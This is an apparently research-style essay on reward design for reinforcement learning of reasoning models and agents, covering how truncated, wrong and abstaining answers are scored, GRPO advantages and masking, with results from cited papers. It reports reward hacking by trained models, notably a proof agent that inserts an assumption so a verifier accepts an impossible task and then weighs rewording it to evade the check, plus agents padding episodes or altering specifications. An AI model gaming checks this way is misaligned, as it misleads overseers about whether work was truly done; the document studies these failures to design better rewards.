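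Models can also learn more from some wrong answers than from others, but a flat penalty scores a finished solution with a wrong answer the same as a page of gibberish. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trained a separate model to write coherent solutions with wrong conclusions and used these as negative examples. This improved results for three models on seven tests, while simpler ways of using wrong answers often did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning.

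The better argument for a penalty is that it can teach a model to admit when it doesn't know. After training, this is safer than guessing if a wrong answer could hurt someone, as with a question about a drug dose. A zero floor cannot teach this, because a guess never scores less than "I don't know".

*TruthRL* compared two ways of scoring abstentions on factual questions. When abstentions and wrong answers both scored −1, which creates the same incentive to guess, an 8-billion-parameter model with access to search results answered 52.2% of questions correctly and 47.7% incorrectly, averaged over four question sets. When abstentions scored 0 instead, it answered 44.4% correctly and 18.8% incorrectly. Whether 29 points fewer errors are worth 8 points fewer correct answers depends on the use. On a set of hard questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with 0 for abstentions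 declined 84.5% of the time, while the other was wrong on nearly all of them.

### Scoring "I don't know" separately

Using three scores predates reasoning models. Godin, Kumar and Mittal (2019), in *Learning When Not to Answer*, trained an agent to answer questions by moving between entries in a database of linked facts, and let it choose "no answer". A correct answer scored 10, "no answer" 0 and a wrong answer −0.1. On a public dataset, the agent answered 58% of the questions and got 40% of those right, while the ordinary agent answered all of them and got 25% right. The share of all questions answered correctly was only 1.3 points lower than the ordinary agent's.

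For a reasoning model, the same idea can keep the wrong-answer penalty without rewarding truncation, as long as unfinished answers do not share the middle score:

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct | +1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 |
| Wrong | −1 |
| Unfinished | −1 |

A model that expects to be wrong now does better by saying "I don't know" than by guessing or running out of tokens. In a group with five wrong answers, two truncated rollouts and one "I don't know", the abstention gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. If truncated rollouts scored 0 like the abstention, all three would get +1.29, and training would reinforce running out of tokens as strongly as abstaining.

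Truncation almost vanished in the logic-puzzle runs in *Honesty over Accuracy*, which supports this design. But "I don't know" has to appear in the samples. If every rollout in a group is wrong or truncated, they all score −1 and the group produces no update, so the prompt should offer "I don't know" as a permitted answer.

### When the model abstains too often

An easy way out can also become too attractive. *TruthRL* varied the score for abstaining while keeping +1 for correct and −1 for wrong answers:

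| Score for abstaining | Completion threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1/4 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 1/2 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 3/4 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the score for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 increased abstentions by 8.6 percentage points, 7.5 of which came from wrong answers. Raising it to +0.5 added another 9.7 points, but 6.1 of those came from correct answers. The paper concludes that 0 is best, based on the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. But that measure favours 0 because it is the same as the reward used at that setting. If each abstention counts as half a correct answer, +0.5 scores higher than 0, by 51.6 to 49.2.

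Godin and colleagues saw more extreme failures. When "no answer" earned as much as a correct answer, the agent learned to respond "no answer" every time. When a correct answer earned 0.625 and a wrong one −0.1, it answered almost no questions, even though the completion threshold was only 14% and the ordinary agent was right 25% of the time. This is probably because an untrained agent is nearly always wrong, so it learns to decline before it learns to answer correctly.

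GRPO can also keep a model abstaining once it does so often. Suppose a typical group of eight contains one attempt and seven abstentions. The attempt's advantage is +2.65 if it is correct and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the size of the penalty, because the group contains only two different scores. On balance, training therefore encourages attempts only if more than half of them succeed. With the penalty of 0.1 in *EchoSpec*, the completion threshold is about 9%, but it rises to 50% once abstention dominates. This may be another reason why the agents in *EchoSpec* declined so many answerable questions.

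Starting from a more capable model should also help, since its early attempts succeed more often. Godin and colleagues first trained their agent on example paths to correct answers. With this training, it answered 54% of the questions in a second dataset, from Amazon's Alexa, instead of 40%, and the share of all questions it got right rose from 15.6% to 18.7%. On the public dataset, it answered slightly fewer questions, but 48% of its answers were right instead of 40%.

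*TruthRL* tried a seemingly more precise remedy, rewarding abstention only on questions that were too hard for the model. It sampled 256 answers to each question before training, then gave +1 for "I don't know" on questions where all of them were wrong. The average result on the paper's own measure fell from 25.6 to 23.2. The paper attributes the drop to the labels staying fixed while the model improved, so that training kept rewarding the model for declining questions it had since learned to answer.

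## Scoring unfinished answers below wrong ones

A developer can keep negative scores and still close the score gap by scoring unfinished answers no higher than wrong ones. Many recipes score unfinished answers below every wrong one.

The expected reward shows what that extra step does. If correct, wrong and unfinished answers score c, w and u,

$$\text{expected reward} = w + (c - w)\,P_{\text{correct}} - (w - u)\,P_{\text{unfinished}}$$

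where each P is the share of rollouts with that outcome. When u equals w, the last term disappears, and the reward depends only on how often the model is right. When u is higher than w, unfinished answers add to the reward, which is the original problem. When u is lower, the model gains by finishing more answers even if no more of them are correct. The fraction (w − u)/(c − w) is an exchange rate. It gives the number of correct answers worth losing to avoid one unfinished answer, and it equals the completion threshold with its sign reversed.

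### A penalty that starts before the limit

*DAPO* calls its version soft overlong punishment. It adds a length term to the basic reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The term is zero up to 16,384 tokens, the length the developers expect an answer to need, and falls in a straight line over the next 4,096. For a rollout of ℓ tokens in that zone, the term is

$$\frac{16{,}384 - \ell}{4{,}096}$$

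and it reaches −1 at the token limit of 20,480.

| Length in tokens | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 or fewer | +1 | −1 |
| 17,408 | +0.75 | −1.25 |
| 18,432 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| 19,456 | +0.25 | −1.75 |
| 20,480 | 0 | −2 |

A rollout that reaches the limit without an answer loses 1 point for the missing answer and 1 for its length, so it scores −2, and no finished answer scores lower.

The slope gives long answers different scores depending on their length before any of them hits the limit. A flat penalty for truncation deducts nothing from an answer that ends one token short of the limit, then deducts the full amount if the answer runs one token longer. Inside the penalty zone, 1,000 extra tokens lower the score by 0.24. A correct answer scores 2 points more than a wrong one of the same length, so those tokens raise the expected score only if they raise the chance of being correct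 by more than 12 percentage points.

The length term doesn't depend on whether there is an answer, so a rollout that stops early without one scores −1, the same as a short wrong answer. An attempt that takes 18,432 tokens has a higher expected reward than giving up at the start only if it succeeds more than a quarter of the time. The punishment therefore makes truncation the worst outcome but leaves some reason to give up early on hard problems.

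In an ablation from March 2025, adding soft overlong punishment raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME from 38% to 41%. The ablation added techniques one at a time, and the recipe already included overlong filtering, which leaves truncated rollouts out of the update. If the filter stayed on, the −2 for truncated answers could have affected training only through the group's mean and standard deviation, and the gain came mostly from shortening answers that did finish. The gain is also only about one problem on a 30-problem test, although the developers averaged 32 attempts at each problem. Because the recipe already punished truncation, the ablation is weak evidence of how well the technique would work against an existing score gap.

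### Rewards with three levels

*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* uses a simpler scheme with no slope. As part of a method for shortening responses, it gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for any output over the limit.

Rewards can produce the same ordering without negative scores. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained a trillion-parameter model on mathematics with 1 point for a correct answer and 1 for the right format. To earn the format point, the model must close its reasoning tags, put the answer in a second pair of tags and then generate the end-of-sequence token. A correct answer in the right format scores 2, a wrong one in the right format scores 1, and any output that does not end properly scores 0. Subtracting 1 from each score gives the previous scheme, so the two produce the same advantages.

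The requirement to stop came from a comparison on a smaller model of 104 billion parameters. Under a looser rule, which checked only the reasoning tags, responses lengthened rapidly while the reward stayed flat. Tang and colleagues read the outputs and found endless garbled text after the answer. Requiring the model to stop prevented this. They describe the garbled text as exploitation of the loose format, but it earned no extra reward. The looser rule gave the model no incentive to stop after answering. The growth in length may have come from the token-level loss. In another of their comparisons, that loss made responses much longer, while averaging within each response kept the length flat.

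*A-RSI* makes stopping a separate term, so that a truncated rollout can still get credit for an answer it has already given. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, plus a bonus f for boxing it, minus a penalty s if the rollout hits the limit or ends without a box. The two weights add up to less than 1, which gives this order:

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, then a normal stop | 1 + f |
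| Correct answer boxed, then cut off | 1 + f − s |
| Wrong answer, then a normal stop | f |
| Wrong answer boxed, then cut off | f − s |
| No boxed answer | −s |

A model that is cut off while double-checking a correct answer still scores higher than one that finishes with a wrong answer. To test this ranking, the developers scored seven versions of a response to each of 1,000 training problems, varying the answer, the format and the way the response ended. Correct answers outscored wrong ones every time. Wrong answers also scored higher every time when the response ended normally. A stopping penalty is meant to have this effect, but it means that the reward can rise while accuracy stays the same.

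The exchange rates differ more than the scores suggest:

| Reward | Correct | Wrong | Unfinished | Correct answers worth losing to avoid one unfinished answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and unfinished tied | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| *DAPO*, answers up to 16,384 tokens | 1 | −1 | −2 | 1/2 |
| *Towards Flash Thinking* | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Tang and colleagues, strict format | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *A-RSI*, no boxed answer | 1 + f | f | −s | f + s, less than 1 |

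The soft punishment has the lowest score in the table, −2, but the schemes whose lowest score is −1 or 0 give up twice as many correct answers for each unfinished one they avoid.

### When training reinforces wrong answers

Scoring unfinished answers lowest raises the advantage of every other answer in the group. In the earlier group of six wrong answers and two truncated rollouts, lowering the score for truncation from 0 to −2 reverses the signs of the advantages. The wrong answers now get +0.58 and the truncated rollouts −1.73, so the update makes all six wrong answers more likely.

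This can happen even when the group contains a correct answer. If correct, wrong and truncated rollouts score 1, 0 and −1, a wrong answer is above the group mean whenever truncated rollouts outnumber correct ones. In a group of one correct, five wrong and two truncated rollouts, the advantages are +1.88, +0.21 and −1.46 respectively. If the scores are 1, −1 and −2, a wrong answer is above the mean only when there are more than twice as many truncated rollouts as correct ones. The same group has exactly twice as many, so its wrong answers get an advantage of 0.

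A little of this pressure may be useful at first, because a model can't give a correct answer without finishing it. But the pressure reinforces a careless guess as much as a careful solution with one mistake.

*Towards Flash Thinking* addresses this by clipping the advantages after calculating them. The method sets any positive advantage of a wrong answer to 0. It raises any negative advantage of a correct answer, which its length penalty can cause, to the smallest positive advantage in the group. In the group with no correct answer, the truncated rollouts keep their −1.73 and the six wrong answers get 0. Training then discourages running over the limit without reinforcing any wrong answer.

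The paper reports that accuracy is lower without clipping, but its comparison switched off both kinds of clipping at once, so it does not show how much harm came from reinforcing wrong answers. With the full method, a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose from 69.3% to 71.1%, and its responses shrank from 7,591 tokens to 4,656. Ordinary GRPO reached 71.3% with 7,263 tokens, and scored 2.3 and 2.8 points higher than the full method on the two AIME tests. The shorter responses seem to have reduced accuracy somewhat on hard problems, but the method changed too much else to attribute the loss to the −1.

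### Checking the order in RUBAS

Even when unfinished answers get a negative score, a finished answer can score lower. *RUBAS* gives every unfinished rollout a flat −0.5, and a finished one can fall below that, especially after the 0.6 deduction for missing reasoning. How easily this happens depends on the range of the rubric score.

The rubric is a list of yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the agent called a forbidden tool. The reward is 2p − 1, where p is the weighted share of criteria that a rollout meets, so meeting none scores −1 and meeting all scores 1.

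| Finished rollout | Range of scores | Scores below an unfinished one when |
|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | −1 to 1 | It meets less than 25% of the weighted criteria |
| Without reasoning | −1.6 to 0.4 | It meets less than 55% of the weighted criteria |

This could matter for harmful requests, which make up 2,000 of the 2,353 training tasks. For these tasks, tool use has a weight of 3, the final response 2.5 and the arguments passed to tools 0.5. An agent that fails every criterion for tool use and the final response but passes those for arguments scores (−3 − 2.5 + 0.5)/6, or −0.83. If the token limit cuts it off after it makes a forbidden tool call but before it responds, it scores −0.5, even though it has already taken the harmful action.

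Unfinished rollouts would need a score of −1.6 or lower to rank at the bottom. It might be better to grade the part of the rollout that exists. According to the paper, truncated rollouts are too incomplete to grade reliably, but almost all its criteria are simple program checks, and a check for a forbidden call works just as well on half a rollout.

The experiments give little evidence that the gap did harm. One of the paper's baselines has a clearer gap. It scores a safe rollout 1, an unsafe one −1 and an unfinished one −0.5, which gives a completion threshold of 1/4. Two models trained normally with this reward, but a third, GLM-4.7-Flash, broke down into repetitive text or stopped calling tools, and did so again with two other random seeds. Although this looks like the expected failure, the gap can't explain every breakdown, because the same model also broke down under a reward that scored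 both unfinished and failed rollouts 0. It also trained stably under the rubric reward, which has a partial gap.

### Agents that never submit

An agent that works over many turns can also fail to finish by using up its turns reading files, running programs and revising its work without submitting anything.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran into this in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* while training models to write programs along with proofs that the programs are correct. A verifier checks each proof against a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do. An agent has 20 turns to write code, test it, run the verifier and submit. It can submit several times, and the best submission counts.

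A submission earns up to 1 point for the share of proof steps that the verifier accepts, plus 2 if the whole proof succeeds. It loses points for cheating, either by altering the specification or by telling the verifier to assume what the agent was supposed to prove.

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification intact | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial attempt | 0 to 1 |
| Altered specification | −1 to 0 |
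| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Assumed something it should have proved | −2 or lower |

Ma and colleagues report that without a penalty for not submitting, the share of episodes with no submission rose over the first twenty steps of a run. They give no figures, but explain that most early submissions score near zero, so submitting nothing is no worse than trying.

A tie alone would not push agents towards silence, but the deductions for cheating probably did, even though an honest failure never scores below zero. The paper also reports that even the untrained model's failed attempts satisfied a share of the proof steps well above zero, so something must have pulled the average down. Suppose honest attempts average 0.3 and 15% of submissions get −2 for assuming what they should prove. The average submission then scores −0.045, so silence at 0 is better. If silence scores −1.5 instead, submitting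 is better unless more than 78% of submissions get the −2.

The stated aim was to score an empty submission below any genuine attempt and above any dishonest one. The scores do not quite do that, because submitting nothing scores higher only than faking a proof. An agent that alters the specification still gets more, between −1 and 0.

The large gap between the scores for silence and faking has a purpose. On one task with an impossible specification, an agent worked out that no solution existed, then inserted an assumption that made the verifier accept its program. After the penalty, the agent spent its next turn considering whether a differently worded assumption would get past the check. An agent with no honest way to succeed should score higher for staying silent than for faking a solution, and higher still for submitting its partial work.

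Ma and colleagues also found that agents learned to pad their episodes when they got credit for individual turns, because an unproductive extra turn slightly increased their reward. They therefore avoided giving credit that way.

Agents can learn to submit answers without a penalty for failing to submit when failed attempts cannot score below zero. In *TreeFlex*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained agents that search through documents and can return to earlier points in their work. A search that never submits an answer scores 0, the same as a wrong answer. Turns with invalid tool calls lose points, but the software keeps each total between 0 and 1, so a failed search never scores less than one that submits nothing. The trained 4-billion-parameter model answered 48.8% of questions on a difficult research test, compared with 41.5% for a conventional agent trained from the same model. The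 experiment did not test other scores for searches that submit nothing.

### Partial credit for solved tasks

When an agent edits software, its changes remain after the rollout ends, so tests can check the repository whether or not the agent declared itself finished. *FrogNano* relies on this to give half credit to runs that solved the task but were truncated. Every failure scores 0, truncated or not, and the developers switched off both the overlong penalty and the masking of truncated rollouts.

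So truncation lowers the score only when the work was good, and a failed attempt doesn't score higher by running longer. The half point also means that a correct repair doesn't count as a failure just because the agent was still checking it when it was cut off.

A length penalty could disturb this order. A completed solution of n tokens scores

$$1 - \alpha \ln\frac{n}{N}$$

once n exceeds a free allowance of N tokens, while truncated solutions always get 0.5. With α = 0.5, a completed solution longer than about 2.7N scores less than a truncated one, and the agent would do better not to declare itself finished. With α = 0.2, that happens only beyond about 12N, which may be more than the limit allows.

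Training did not make the agent prone to running out of time. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, premature termination accounted for 7% of its failures and faulty reasoning for 91%. In a version of the test where different software controlled the agent, it reached the turn limit in 9.8% of runs, down from 31.6% before training.

The biggest improvement came before any reinforcement learning, when the developers replaced the software controlling the model. With the first version, about 96% of the untrained model's runs reached the turn limit, often because the model never used the command for submitting its work. The simpler replacement treats any response without a tool call as the final answer. The share of problems solved rose from 8.3% to 37.2%, while a much larger model scored 66.5% with either version. Some agents that never submit may be struggling with the submission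 procedure, and lowering their scores for not submitting is a slow way to fix that.

### Long solutions and rushed guesses

The simplest objection to a low score for truncation, already raised, is that it also punishes sound reasoning that runs out of tokens. The soft punishment also lowers the scores of long answers that do finish. Suppose six rollouts in a group of eight give correct answers within 16,384 tokens, a seventh is correct at 18,432 tokens and the last is a short wrong answer. The long correct answer scores 0.5, but the group averages 0.69, so its advantage is −0.28 and training discourages a correct solution that fitted under the limit. Vollmer found the same inversion with length penalties.

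On hard problems, the greater risk is a rushed guess. The model in the earlier example can answer now and be right 40% of the time, or continue and solve 42% of problems while leaving 30% unfinished.

| Score for an unfinished answer | Answer now | Continue | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | +0.14 | Continue |
| −1 | −0.20 | −0.16 | Continue |
| −2 | −0.20 | −0.46 | Answer now |

In this example, wrong answers always score −1. If unfinished answers also score −1, the better choice between guessing and a longer attempt is whichever solves more problems. Guessing becomes the better choice once the score for unfinished answers drops below about −1.13, so it is better at −2. When a longer attempt adds only a little accuracy, scoring unfinished answers even slightly below wrong ones can therefore favor guessing.

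*A-RSI* gives two examples of a model finishing without a sound solution. One question asks how many times larger one square in a diagram is than another. The original model tried one incompatible layout after another until it reached the 8,192-token limit. The trained model had similar trouble, but after 5,140 tokens it wrote "I think I have to accept" and gave the correct answer, 25, although its derivation was still inconsistent. In the other case, the model misread a spectrum but remembered the right value for a chemical bond length and stopped. The developers chose these cases as illustrations and do not attribute them to the stopping penalty, but both answers count as improvements in the accuracy score.

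The same paper measures how much such gains depend on the token limit. With a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, its trained model beat the original by an average of 4.08 points across eleven tests. With 8,192 tokens, the lead fell to 3.25 points. For a model trained by another method, called MM-Zero, the lead fell from 4.18 to 2.45 points. Part of the improvement at the tighter limit therefore came from finishing in time.

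Another comparison separates the two effects more directly. Two versions of the model trained with the same reward, one on new problems and the other still on old ones. The version trained on new problems scored 2.05 points higher. Answers that both versions completed reduced its lead by 0.60 points, while the remaining answers added 2.66. A developer who lowers the score for truncation should likewise measure accuracy among finished answers separately, since the overall score can rise while the reasoning gets no better.

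A very low score can also obscure smaller differences in reward. Ma and colleagues tried algorithms that, like PPO, train a second network to predict the reward. That network learned the large penalties at the expense of the graded credit for partial proofs, which reversed the intended order. They used GRPO instead, which needs no such network.

### Softer penalties and longer limits

One option is to make the penalty smaller. If a truncated answer scores −1.1 and a wrong one −1, the exchange rate falls from 1/2 to 1/20. In the group with one correct answer, five wrong and two truncated, the wrong answers get advantages of −0.33 and the truncated ones −0.48, so training discourages both. But in groups with no correct answer, normalisation again cancels the size of the gap, so wrong answers still get +0.58 and truncated ones −1.73. A smaller penalty therefore needs another change as well,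 such as dropping those groups, clipping the advantages or no longer dividing by the standard deviation.

The full *DAPO* recipe includes dynamic sampling, but its ablation added that step after the soft punishment. The run that scored 41% therefore lacked dynamic sampling, so groups without a correct answer could still reinforce wrong ones.

Widening the penalty zone would also soften the punishment. Doubling it to 8,192 tokens would halve the penalty added by each extra token. But with the same limit, the zone would start at 12,288 tokens instead of 16,384, so more correct answers would lose some reward.

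In the proof-writing task, an agent can submit a rough attempt to avoid the −1.5 and then keep working on a better one, because submitting does not end the episode and a later failure cannot lower the score of an earlier submission. A model that gives a single written answer has to choose between guessing early and risking no answer at all. Repeated submission works because the verifier can grade each attempt immediately and an agent loses 0.25 for resubmitting an unchanged program. It does not help an agent that needs more time, and running out of turns remained the main way the trained models failed.

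Raising the limit most directly addresses the complaint about sound reasoning, because fewer good solutions are then cut off. Tang and colleagues started with a limit of about 4,000 tokens and doubled it every 800 steps until it reached 64,000. This saves computing time early in training, when responses are short, and makes room for longer solutions as the model learns to write them.

Longer limits also have diminishing returns. When Tang and colleagues compared limits of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens on the smaller model, responses under the higher limit were nearly twice as long but received only slightly more reward. Responses kept growing even on easy problems that the model already solved at the first attempt. A longer limit therefore works best alongside a change that stops this general growth. To that end, Tang and colleagues averaged the loss within each response in their later training.

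A model can also learn to work to different limits. In the last stage of training, Tang and colleagues sorted problems into three levels of difficulty, each with its own token limit and its own instruction in the prompt. Here are the trained model's results on the 2026 AIME, with average lengths across all their tests:

| Mode | Token limit in training | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
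| Low | About 4,000 | 68.8% | 2,353 |
| Medium | About 16,000 | 90.8% | 8,085 |
| High | 64,000 or more | 91.4% | 20,817 |

The average length stayed well under the limit in every mode, so the model had learned to fit its work to the instruction. Accuracy was still 22 points lower in the low mode than in the medium one. Most of the benefit of a longer limit came by 16,000 tokens, and beyond that the model used more than twice as many tokens to gain another 0.6 points.

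## Leaving truncated rollouts out of the update

Any score for a truncated rollout is a guess about how it would have ended. Masking avoids the guess by leaving truncated rollouts out of the update. *DAPO* calls this overlong filtering. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025) call it overlength response masking in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, and explain that a low score can punish sound reasoning.

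### How many cut-off rollouts were close to an answer

That reason is strongest when the token limit is low. Chen and colleagues measured response lengths for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, its correct responses averaged 7,634 tokens and its incorrect ones 19,420. A limit of 8,000 tokens would therefore cut off many attempts that would have succeeded. A limit of 20,000 would let most of those finish, and most of the attempts it cut off would have been wrong.

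*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family with limits of 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. The truncation rate was similar under both, so most responses that exceeded 32,000 tokens also exceeded 64,000. Few of the responses cut off at 32,000 tokens can therefore have been close to an answer.

In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined which responses the token limit cut off during training. At a limit of 20,000 tokens, they were often repetitive text that never ended. At 8,000, more of them were extended reasoning that had not broken down. Masking truncated responses protects useful work at the 8,000-token limit, but at 20,000 it mainly spares repetitive text from a penalty.

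### What the mask does to a group

A group of eight rollouts might contain two correct answers, two wrong answers and four truncated rollouts. Correct answers score 1, while wrong answers and truncated rollouts both score 0. The software can mask the truncated rollouts before it calculates the group's mean and standard deviation, so that only finished answers count towards them, or afterwards, so that the zeros from truncated rollouts still count.

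| Treatment of truncated rollouts | Correct | Wrong | Truncated | Completion threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Masked after the mean | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Masked before the mean | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1/2 |

Without a mask, training discourages wrong and truncated rollouts equally. With either mask, it discourages only wrong answers, which restores the incentive not to finish even though no reward is negative.

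The last column shows how strong it is. A rollout whose score equals the group's mean gets an advantage of 0, so masking a truncated rollout has the same effect as giving it the mean score. If masking happens before the mean is computed, that mean is the accuracy of the finished answers, here 1/2. Suppose an attempt has only a 30% chance of ending in a correct answer. Finishing it has an expected advantage of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, while running out of tokens has an advantage of 0.

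More generally, let f be the share of rollouts that finish and let a be the accuracy of those that do. With rewards of 1 and 0, the completion threshold is a if the mask comes first and f × a if it comes second.

When the model stops finishing its weaker attempts during training, the accuracy of its finished answers rises. With the earlier mask, this raises the threshold, so attempts that were worth finishing before may no longer be. With the later mask, each extra truncated rollout adds a zero to the mean, which lowers the threshold again.

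The pressure is indirect in both cases. A masked rollout never gets a positive advantage, so training can't reinforce truncation itself. Training can only make wrong endings less likely, and some of the probability they lose may shift to continuing the text. The model can also leave weak attempts unfinished while completing strong ones only if its text contains some sign that an attempt is going badly.

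If the reward depends only on correctness, masking truncated rollouts before computing the mean also cancels the effect of a zero floor, which a developer might add to make finishing worthwhile. The finished answers then have only two possible scores, and GRPO gives them the same advantages whether a wrong answer scores 0 or −1.

Masking does help when truncated rollouts score higher than wrong answers. In the earlier group of six wrong answers at −1 and two truncated rollouts at 0, the truncated ones got an advantage of +1.73. Masking them before computing the mean leaves six equal scores and no update. This is better than reinforcing truncation, but scoring truncated rollouts at −1 would also produce no update in this group, and it would still discourage truncation in groups that contain a correct answer.

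### The Skywork experiment

He et al. compared all three treatments. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, 256 problems per batch and 16 rollouts per problem. Correct answers scored 1, and wrong and truncated ones scored 0. They wanted the model to reason better within the limit instead of merely writing less.

| | No mask | Masked after the mean | Masked before the mean |
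|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation rate | Fell | Between the other two | Rose steadily |
| Overall accuracy in training | Rose | Rose | Fell |
| Accuracy of finished answers | Fell sharply at first | Fell sharply at first | Rose |
| 2024 AIME accuracy with a 32,000-token limit | Same | Same | Same |

Masking truncated rollouts before computing the mean made finished answers more accurate, as intended. But the chance of finishing fell so much that overall accuracy, which is the product of the two, also fell. He et al. write that this "appears to be a form of reward hacking".

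The label fits if we measure the reward that reaches the update. The masked update depends only on differences among finished answers, and a model can raise the accuracy of those answers by not finishing the attempts it would have got wrong. The model was not exploiting the ordinary reward, because its average over all rollouts went down.

The test with 32,000 tokens supports this reading. Few responses reach that limit, so the test measures what the model can do when it has room to finish. If masking had taught the model to reason better, accuracy should have improved on this test, and it didn't. He and colleagues suggest another cause, that the rising truncation rate left fewer rollouts to learn from in each update. That could explain the lack of improvement, but not why truncation rose.

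Comparing the two masks reveals more about the cause. Both remove the penalty for truncation, and at the start of training both leave the same rollouts out of the update. They differ only in whether the zero rewards of truncated rollouts count towards the mean and standard deviation. The truncation rate climbed and overall accuracy fell only when those zeros were excluded, so the missing penalty cannot be the whole cause. The result also agrees with the thresholds of a and f × a. However, each treatment had only one run, and nobody has repeated the comparison with a second model.

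He et al. left the mask out of their final recipe. Without it, the first stage of training cut the average AIME response from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 at similar accuracy. They had worried that penalising truncation would permanently limit the model to short answers, but length and accuracy both increased when they raised the token limit in later stages.

Chen and colleagues had seen a milder version of the problem when they tested masking alongside several rewards and selection rules meant to encourage longer reasoning. Masking made responses longer, though less so than a direct bonus for length. As responses grew, fewer finished within the limit, and accuracy fell.

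### Results in favour of masking

Other teams found that masking helped. It was the first change that *DAPO* made to ordinary GRPO, and it raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME from 30% to 36%. Of the paper's changes, only dynamic sampling raised the score more. The paper also reports that masking made training much more stable.

The baseline gave truncated rollouts a punitive score. If that score was −1, the same as for a wrong answer, the advantages were identical to those in the Skywork run without a mask, because when there are only two distinct scores, only their order affects the advantages. So the use of a negative score instead of zero probably does not explain why *DAPO* gained and Skywork did not. *DAPO* describes masking the loss of truncated samples, which suggests that their scores still counted towards the group's mean, as in the milder of the two Skywork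 masks.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, tested masking at four token limits while training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Within each stage, the masked and unmasked runs started from the same model. Masking gave a clear benefit at 8,000 tokens, a smaller one at 16,000 and almost none at 24,000. At 32,000 tokens the unmasked run did better:

| Final stage, limit of 32,000 tokens in training | 2024 AIME | 2025 AIME | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
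|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked, tested with 32,000 tokens | 70.2% | 62.3% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Unmasked, tested with 32,000 tokens | 71.4% | 63.5% | 53.5% | 48.0% |
| Masked, tested with 64,000 tokens | 72.4% | 64.5% | 53.5% | 45.7% |
| Unmasked, tested with 64,000 tokens | 73.0% | 64.8% | 54.5% | 48.7% |

LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems. The study attributes the result to shorter responses, because a model penalized for exceeding the length limit learns to finish within it. Doubling the limit at test time helped the masked model slightly more than the unmasked one on three of the four tests, which fits that explanation, but the masked model still scored lower.

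The AIME differences are too small to settle much. The paper puts the standard deviation of a 2024 AIME score, averaged over 64 attempts, at 0.7 points. The difference between two such scores then has a standard deviation of about 1 point, and the gap at 32,000 tokens is 1.2. The three-point gap on the newer programming set is more persuasive. The case for masking at a tight limit and against masking at a loose one depends more on the trend over four stages than on any single comparison.

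*Tricks or Traps* found the same trend in Qwen3-8B and its base version, which has not been fine-tuned to follow instructions. Masking helped substantially at a limit of 8,000 tokens but little at 20,000. At 20,000, masked models also wrote longer responses than unmasked ones, as expected when exceeding the limit carries no penalty. At 8,000, the masked models' responses became shorter.

One result in the paper seems to count against the whole argument about incentives. Without a mask, a growing share of the truncated responses repeated text without stopping, but with a mask that share fell and stayed low. Liu and colleagues think that masking helps a model tell a completed response from an interrupted one and so learn better when to stop.

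But if masking leads to longer responses, more coherent attempts hit the limit, and the repetitive share of truncated responses falls even if the model loops as often as before. Suppose 6 of every 100 rollouts loop until the limit. They make up 60% of the truncated rollouts if 10 hit the limit and 30% if 20 do. The explanation may still be right, but the number of looping rollouts per hundred would test it better.

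### Why the studies disagree

| Experiment | Token limit | Truncated at the start | Effect of masking on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 8,000 | About 40% | None when tested at 32,000 |
| *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* | 8,000 | About 30% | Clear gain |
| *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* | 24,000 | Not given | About none |
| *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* | 32,000 | Not given | Small loss |
| *Tricks or Traps* | 8,000 | Not given | Substantial gain |
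| *Tricks or Traps* | 20,000 | Not given | Little gain |
| *DAPO* | 16,384 to 20,480 | Not given | Gain of 6 points |

(The figure of 40% comes from a Skywork run with the same starting model and limit.)

The token limit explains the pattern within the two studies that varied it, plausibly because a tighter limit cuts off more attempts that would have succeeded. But it cannot explain why Skywork saw no benefit at 8,000 tokens, where both of the others saw their largest benefit. Nor can it explain why *DAPO* gained six points at a limit where *Tricks or Traps* found little benefit.

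The share of rollouts truncated at the start of training doesn't explain the difference in results either. Liu and colleagues attribute their gain at an 8,000-token limit to the 30% of responses that exceeded it, because penalising those would have added noise. If that were the reason, Skywork should have gained more, since it began with more truncation.

Repetitive outputs partly explain why masking helps less at higher token limits, where more of the truncated answers it shields from a penalty are loops. They explain little about Skywork's result, because its 8,000-token limit was shorter than its starting model's average response to an AIME problem. Much of what the limit cut off must have been ordinary reasoning, where masking should work best.

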